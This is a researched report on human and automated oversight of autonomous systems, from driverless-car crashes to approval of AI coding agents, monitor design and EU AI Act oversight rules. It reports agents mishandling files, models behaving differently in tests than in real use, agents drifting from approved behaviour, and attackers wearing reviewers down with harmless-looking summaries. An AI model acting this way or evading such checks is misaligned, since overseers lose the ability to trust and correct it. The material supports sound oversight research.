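### The Uber crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat to intervene. The following timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

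| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Keeps changing the classification and fails to predict her path | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
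| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts to plan a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | Hits the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Brakes 0.7 seconds later |

Each time the software changed its classification, it discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard for no reason. The operator was the main protection in an emergency, but the car gave her no alert when the delay began. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking.

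At 44 mph the car covered about 20 metres a second. Police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres. An operator who took 1.5 seconds to react would have travelled another 30 metres before braking, so she would have had to notice the pedestrian about 2.6 seconds before impact to stop in time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The alert came when the car was less than four metres from the pedestrian.

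The operator had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. On the previous lap of the route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely reviewed how operators behaved, though it had the means to do so. The operator could have prevented the death, but Uber had given her a task that people predictably do badly. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors never charged Uber.

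### How long drivers need to retake control

A driver at SAE Level 3, unlike a test operator, is allowed to look away from the road, so the time needed to retake control matters more.

In a 2009 simulator study described on Visual Expert, a human-factors consultant's website, a vehicle moved into the driver's lane from the side. People driving manually responded after about 0.9 seconds, and people supervising an automated car responded after about 2.4 seconds. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a car travels 47 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds.

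Drivers also differ widely in how long they take to resume control. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers under no time pressure took between about 2 and 26 seconds. A system designed for the average driver would therefore hand over too quickly for many. In an ordinary handover, United Nations rules for Level 3 systems give the driver at least ten seconds before the car starts to stop by itself. That may not be enough time to understand a complicated scene, and a driver can take the wheel before noticing a motorcycle alongside.

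### Tesla and the driver who remains responsible

Tesla's driver assistance is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road constantly. Five days after the Uber crash, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a damaged highway barrier in Mountain View, California, and its driver died. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) attributed the crash to the system's limitations and to the driver, who relied on it too much and was probably distracted by a game on his phone. It also criticised Tesla's monitoring of driver engagement as ineffective.

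NHTSA analysed 467 crashes involving Autopilot. In 211 of them, the car hit something in front of it that an attentive driver would have had enough time to respond to. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add warnings and controls, and within months NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the fix was enough.

Courts have disagreed about who is responsible. Two California juries sided with Tesla in 2023. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash in Florida, in which a driver using Autopilot looked for a dropped phone and killed a woman standing beside a parked car. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly as punishment, and the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Separately, California's Department of Motor Vehicles found in December 2025 that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers, and Tesla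 stopped using it in its marketing there. The Miami verdict shows that a manufacturer can share liability for a driver's lapse of attention even when its instructions tell drivers to stay alert, though it doesn't settle the law.

### How people approve the actions of AI agents

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed AI agent systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation. The best evidence on how people check agents comes from coding agents, which ask a programmer for permission before they run commands or change files. This evidence may not apply to purchasing and trading agents.

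People delegate more as they gain experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined the use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users seem to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and intervening when needed. But an interruption may only change the agent's direction, so the figures do not show whether these users catch more errors.

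Fatigue is one reason supervisors miss errors. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had turned on automatic approval.

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% if only one action in 1,000 were wrong. Researchers have to plant errors to find out whether people are checking. Anthropic replaced one prompt in each tester's session with a clearly dangerous command. Dissanayake and her colleagues gave programmers code that passed the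 supplied checks but had a hidden defect. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues mixed forbidden requests with legitimate ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan included actions that went beyond what the user had requested.

| Study | Reviewers | Planted errors | Share caught |
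|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | Hidden defects in a third of tasks | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 20 people with an ordinary prompt | Half of the requests | 45% |
| Yan | People without a software background, approving each action | 7 of 18 actions | About 60% |

The tasks differ too much for a strict ranking. Real reviewers may do worse than the lower three rows suggest, because errors are much rarer in normal use. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. But Anthropic's testers were working on a test project with little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest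 in the result, since it was introducing an automatic replacement for the prompts.

Participants' confidence in Dissanayake's study was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect. In 79% of the cases where they missed it, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Better programmers fixed more defects, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found a similar weakness, as some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

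### Why most flags are false alarms

Even a good reviewer will raise mostly false alarms if errors are rare. Suppose one action in 1,000 is wrong, and a reviewer flags 80% of wrong actions and 5% of sound ones. Among 100,000 actions, the reviewer flags 80 of the 100 wrong ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 sound ones, so only about 1.6% of the 5,075 flags point to real errors.

In general, with an error rate p, a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f:

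share of flags that are real = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

| Change | Errors caught out of 100 | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| Reviewer catches every error | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| False-alarm rate falls from 5% to 0.5% | 80 | 500 | 14% |
| Reviewer sees only the riskiest 1% of actions, which contain half the errors | 40 | 48 | 46% |

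Catching more of the errors barely changes the share of flags that are correct, because sound actions far outnumber wrong ones. Reducing false alarms helps much more. Flags are most reliable when the supervisor reviews only the riskiest actions, but 60 errors then get through instead of 20, so this makes sense only if the unreviewed errors do little harm or are easy to reverse.

A supervisor who handles the flags in the first row sees about 62 false alarms for every real error. The supervisor has good reason to expect the next flag to be false and may start dismissing flags unread, as Citigroup's trader did with hundreds of warnings.

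### Can better supervision solve this?

Defenders of human supervision can reply that badly designed jobs cause these failures. Some changes to job design help, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

Reviewers who get fewer alerts should have more attention for each one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) shows that if reviewers tire, sending them every action can be less safe than sending them a selection. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. But the way a system reduces alerts matters. In Yan's study, people who set standing rules in advance saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet they blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than people who approved every action. They had mostly chosen the rule "ask", and then approved most of the unwanted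 actions when prompted.

There is stronger evidence for clearer alerts. Hossain and colleagues describe an agent that asks to send a report to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the report contains raw invoice data that the user had said not to send. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of such forbidden requests. When the screen showed the original instruction and stated the combined effect of the agent's steps, they approved 24%. Much of the gain came from the extra information, since a full log of the same facts lowered approvals to 32.5%, and the difference between the log and the clearer screen could be due to chance. With the clearer screen, the median decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and reviewers refused 14% of legitimate requests, up from 8%. If one action in 1,000 were wrong, only about 0.5% of their refusals would be correct.

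A clearer display can also give supervisors false confidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of an agent's steps and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster with the new design, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

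The half-hour limit on attention is a reason to rotate supervisors, although none of the studies of AI agents tested rotation. It should help a person who watches a quiet screen more than one who handles a steady stream of requests. It does little against complacency, since the replacement may trust the machine just as much. Bainbridge also observed that operators need 15 to 30 minutes to build up a picture of the process, so a trading desk that changed supervisors every half hour would need overlapping shifts, and so more staff.

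Training with simulated faults lets people practise on problems they rarely meet. After Dissanayake's participants saw how their first three solutions had performed, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in those three to 51% in the next three. Familiarity with the task may explain part of the rise. Alertness faded quickly after a fault. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task directly after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that occasional drills are not enough.

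Bainbridge opposed making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. A company can avoid this loss of trust by planting false orders or commands that the software cancels before they take effect. Planted faults also measure how many errors reviewers catch, which approval rates cannot do. But planted faults cover only the problems that trainers think of, so Bainbridge also recommended teaching general strategies for unfamiliar ones.

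In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic AI check blocked 89.0% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, while the human testers blocked 13.6%. The testers blocked only six commands that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. In a separate test, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the check with synthetic examples. The check missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Both tests involved coding, so they don't show how well an AI reviewer would judge a purchase or a trade.

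An AI reviewer may also share the blind spots of the agent it checks, as happened when Anthropic put one model in charge of another in its shop. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure this:

coincident-failure ratio = share of the agent's own errors that the reviewer misses ÷ share of independently planted errors that it misses

If a reviewer misses 30% of a purchasing agent's own errors but only 10% of errors planted by someone else, the ratio of the two miss rates is 3. A test with only planted errors would make this reviewer look far better than it is. A ratio of 1 would mean that the reviewer and the agent fail independently. Models from different suppliers may still share training data, so a company should measure the ratio instead of assuming that using a second supplier makes the failures independent.

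Ghanem applies the same reasoning to people. Someone who reads the machine's verdict before forming an opinion is no longer an independent check. A buyer who reviews an unusual order should therefore decide before seeing the AI reviewer's verdict. This takes longer, so it suits a few large orders better than thousands of small ones.

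## Which oversight remains necessary, and how should it vary with the stakes?

Human reviewers miss many errors, but a system without them needs another safeguard. People who work on AI oversight disagree about which safeguards to use. Some want a person to approve every consequential action, some would rely mainly on limits and monitoring, and some argue that human intervention can itself be dangerous.

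### Three positions on human approval

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority holds that people must approve consequential actions by AI agents. Its framework names four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and boundaries set by the user. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, describes the framework. ExxonMobil applies a similar principle to its AI adviser for oilfield engineers. Zheng and colleagues explain that the company has no independent source for checking the adviser's conclusions, and that judging them takes engineering experience. An engineer can reject a wrong recommendation before anyone installs the equipment.

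Others consider approval of every action unrealistic. Breeden made this point about finance, where regulators had not designed their frameworks for autonomous agents. The Singapore Consensus goes further, calling it impossible for people to approve each action as agents carry out longer chains of them. It recommends that people make decisions at selected points, chosen by the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Monitoring, batch reviews and checks by other AI systems would cover the rest. Seers reported for Reuters that the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, called for tighter safeguards in June 2026 because agents pose a distinct challenge to human oversight.

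Approval fatigue is a real weakness, even though some contributors to the Singapore Consensus work for companies that sell agents and benefit from fewer interruptions. According to the report, researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit it by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries.

The view that human intervention can make a well-tested system less safe has influenced the design of driverless vehicles. Aurora's trucks accept no remote steering or braking, partly to keep outsiders from taking control. After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo made its cars request fewer confirmations. The school bus case in Austin supports this view because the car drove on after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer.

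*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against relying on individual reviewers because people take shortcuts. It cites the policy scholar Ben Green's proposal for institutional oversight, under which institutions would have to justify and evaluate a system and submit it to democratic review.

### What divides them

The first two camps are closer than they seem. Breeden's doubts are about approving every action, while IMDA asks for approval only at certain checkpoints. Both could accept requiring a buyer to approve a new medicine supplier but not a routine order of tea. They could still disagree about how many actions count as consequential.

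Two facts about an action settle much of the argument: whether there is time to review it, and whether anyone can undo it.

| | Staff can undo the action | Nobody can undo the action |
|---|---|---|
| Time to review | Let the system act and review its actions in batches. Example: a tea order that the supplier has not packed | A person approves the action first. Example: the first payment to a new medicine supplier |
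| No time to review | Automatic limits and a quick way to reverse errors. Example: an automatic change to stock records | Strict limits, strong evidence before release and an automatic safe state. Example: emergency braking |

Companies can sometimes make more actions reversible. According to the Singapore Consensus, Google Cloud recommends grouping an agent's actions so that staff can reverse each group together. This would work for inventory records but not for a completed trade, which the company could not reverse unless the other party agreed.

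The quality of the supervisor matters too, because a reviewer can cause errors as well as prevent them. Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of its decisions. The reviewer corrects a share d of the errors but wrongly overrules a share f of the sound decisions. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

e × d > (1 − e) × f

A reviewer who corrects 80% of errors but wrongly overrules 1% of sound decisions would reduce total errors only if the system's error rate is above about 1.2%. Over 10,000 decisions, a system that errs once in 20 makes 500 errors, and review cuts them to 195. A system that errs once in 1,000 makes only 10 errors, and review raises the total to about 102.

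The formula gives every wrong intervention the same weight as a system error, though the harm often differs. A buyer who wrongly holds a tea order delays it by a day, while a remote worker who wrongly holds a robotaxi at a junction may block an ambulance. A human veto is therefore most useful where waiting does little harm.

The case against intervention also depends on how well pre-release evidence represents real use. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are good evidence about injuries on city streets, but its cars still drove repeatedly into closed freeway lanes. The evidence for AI agents is weaker. Breeden notes that some models behave differently in tests than in real life, and Bengio and colleagues add that an agent that retains information between sessions may drift from the behaviour its developers approved. Leaving a system alone is easier to justify when its software is fixed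 and it has often met the same conditions than when it is an agent that keeps learning from its surroundings.

### The three sectors compared

| | Driverless vehicles | Trading | Supply chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | Seconds or less | Fractions of a second to minutes | Hours to weeks |
| Reversibility | None for serious injury | Partial, often at a loss | Good until the goods leave the supplier; none for a patient harmed by a shortage |
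| Safe state | Parked out of traffic, with a way for staff to move the vehicle | No open orders, with a person managing the remaining positions | A fixed reorder rule or the last approved plan, while stock lasts |
| Who can stop the system | The operating company; in California, also the state through its permits | The trading firm or its broker; an exchange can pause trading | The company that uses it; a supplier can refuse an order |
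| Who must report incidents | In the US, companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA | In the EU, financial firms must report major technology incidents to their supervisors | Nobody has a general duty to report a wrong order; drug makers must report some expected shortages |

Outside protection is fastest in trading, where an exchange can pause a market within seconds. California banned Waymo from freeway driving several days after the incidents that prompted the ban. In supply chains, an outsider may never learn that an agent made a mistake, so the company's own checks matter most.

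The reporting duties also leave gaps. In the EU, for example, bad trading by an agent may not count as a technology incident if the computers are working normally.

### Functions that remain necessary

Someone or something has to perform six functions in every sector, whether or not a person approves individual actions.

Limiting where a system can operate keeps it out of situations in which nobody has shown that it works. Keeping Waymo's cars off freeways, for example, gave protection that did not depend on the latest software fix. Authority limits and a list of approved suppliers similarly restrict a purchasing agent.

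Operators need a way to stop a system in a safe state, because simply halting it can cause harm. Developers should test whether the stop function works when the system misjudges its situation, as Cruise's car did when it dragged a pedestrian.

Bengio and colleagues recommend placing an agent's stop function outside its reasoning process so that the agent cannot interfere with it. They also describe a "containment ladder" from IBM, which first slows an agent's use of tools, then cuts off sensitive resources, and shuts the agent down permanently only in critical cases. A company could use the ladder to block a purchasing agent's payments while still letting it track deliveries.

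Monitoring must be independent of the system because a faulty system may also misjudge its own performance. In Anthropic's shop, a simple program that compared selling prices with purchase costs would have been a more independent check than a second agent built on the same model.

Incident reporting lets regulators and other companies notice a pattern before it causes serious harm. The US crash-reporting rule did not capture Waymo's school bus violations, so a useful reporting requirement would also cover near misses.

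A system needs a named accountable person because an alert achieves nothing unless someone has to act on it. At Citigroup, staff covering for absent colleagues did not act on the alerts they received. Naming someone would not have solved this on its own, because the role only determines whom to blame unless the accountable person also has a trained deputy and the power to stop the system.

Companies should expand a system's authority only after gathering evidence, because good results under tight limits may not continue under looser ones. The Andon Labs agent that ordered too many candles, for example, had fewer restrictions than the one in Anthropic's shop.

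A company can perform these functions for its own system, but it cannot control how that system interacts with others. Bengio and colleagues warn that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system, and that no single party can prevent this. If many hospitals' agents inflate their orders during a shortage, the supplier or a regulator has to divide the stock.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

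The EU's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of high-risk AI systems in Article 14. The provider, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people responsible must be able, as appropriate, to:

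- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 sets a strict approval rule only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. For most systems, Article 14 is therefore closer to Breeden's position than to a requirement that a person approve every action.

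The provider has to enable people to oversee the system, but they may still miss errors. Knowing about the risk of over-reliance also gives weak protection, given how often reviewers in experiments missed planted faults. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is "effective" or when a supervisor understands a system well enough. A provider could plant errors and count how many its reviewers catch, but Article 14 does not specify how many they must catch.

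These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force and postponed them. The regulation's stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices.

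### How far Article 14 reaches each sector

Article 14 will not apply directly to robotaxis. The Act lists motor vehicles in Section B of Annex I, which covers products that remain under their own sector's laws. The amended Article 2(2) applies only a few of the Act's provisions to high-risk AI in these products, and those provisions do not include Article 14 or the duty to report serious incidents.

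The requirements can still reach vehicles indirectly. The Act's full title, as given in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), lists two motor vehicle regulations among the laws it amends. Articles 102 to 109 require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account in sector rules, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Under the Digital Omnibus, these laws are expected to include equivalent requirements "in due course", with no date given for cars.

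The high-risk list mentions road traffic. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page explains that this entry concerns safety components used to manage and operate infrastructure. It could cover a safety system for traffic signals, but it does not apply to cars.

Trading is not on the high-risk list. The eight areas in INNOQ's *Annex III* summary are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Essential services include credit scoring but not share trading. A bank's trading agent therefore remains mainly subject to RTS 6, the EU's rules for algorithmic trading.

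Most supply chain agents also fall outside Article 14. Software that assigns warehouse tasks according to workers' behaviour can be high-risk because employment is on the list. The Digital Omnibus moved machinery, which can include warehouse robots, from Section A of Annex I to Section B, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. The EU could therefore require stricter oversight of software that assigns warehouse work than of an agent that orders a hospital's drugs.

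### When to grant more autonomy and when to withdraw it

Suppose a grocer's AI agent drafts 100 orders a day for dried and tinned goods, and a buyer approves each one. The company wants to let the agent send orders of up to €5,000 without approval. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) makes each increase in autonomy depend on demonstrated reliability. Cheng, Cheng and Siu have not tested their conceptual framework in practice, so the grocer needs to set its own thresholds.

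It can start with the largest loss it might suffer before anyone notices an error:

possible loss = daily spending limit × days until someone notices × share of the value lost

Suppose an AI system can order up to €20,000 of goods a day, and the company loses 30% on any it doesn't want. The company could lose up to €6,000 if staff check the orders every day, or €42,000 if they check once a week. If it is willing to risk only €10,000, it would need daily checks or a lower spending limit.

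Next, the company needs evidence from a trial in which the buyer decides on each order before seeing the agent's draft. If the company accepts one serious error in 500 orders, it needs about 1,500 orders without a serious error, or 15 days of orders, to be 95% confident that the agent meets this standard. But orders on the same day use the same sales data, so their errors may not be independent, and the 15 days may not include a public holiday. The company should extend the trial to cover a holiday and some planted faults, such as a sales file that arrives twice.

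The company should also switch the agent off for a day to see whether the fixed reorder rule and the buyers can cope without it. If they can, a named purchasing manager can grant the permission for three months, limited to one warehouse and one version of the model. Buyers should continue to place some orders by hand, because they may otherwise lose the skills they would need if the company withdrew the permission.

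Some events should immediately end the agent's permission to order without approval, before anyone has found the cause. These include an order that gets past the spending limit, a failure of the independent monitoring, and an untested change to the model or its tools. The buyer then goes back to approving every order. Zheng and colleagues support this kind of step back, which doesn't require reassessing what the agent can do.

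The company has to choose how many ordinary errors to tolerate. The table shows the chance that it will withdraw the permission within 500 orders, or five days, if errors are independent and staff find all of them.

| Serious errors that trigger withdrawal | If the error rate is still one in 500 | If it has risen to one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 99% |
| 2 | 26% | 96% |
| 4 | 2% | 74% |

Withdrawal is easy for this company because the buyer only has to resume approving orders, so it can set the trigger at two errors and accept some false alarms. When an error could kill someone, one event should be enough to restrict the system. For instance, if a robotaxi enters a closed freeway lane, its operator should take the fleet off freeways without waiting for a second case.

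Even after a software fix, the agent should regain the permission only by passing the trial again, including situations similar to the one in which it failed. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes again after the company relied on a software fix in June 2026.

If the grocer wants to raise the limit to €20,000 per order, it has to recalculate the possible loss and run a new trial with large orders. Thousands of successful small orders would be weak evidence that the agent can handle large ones.
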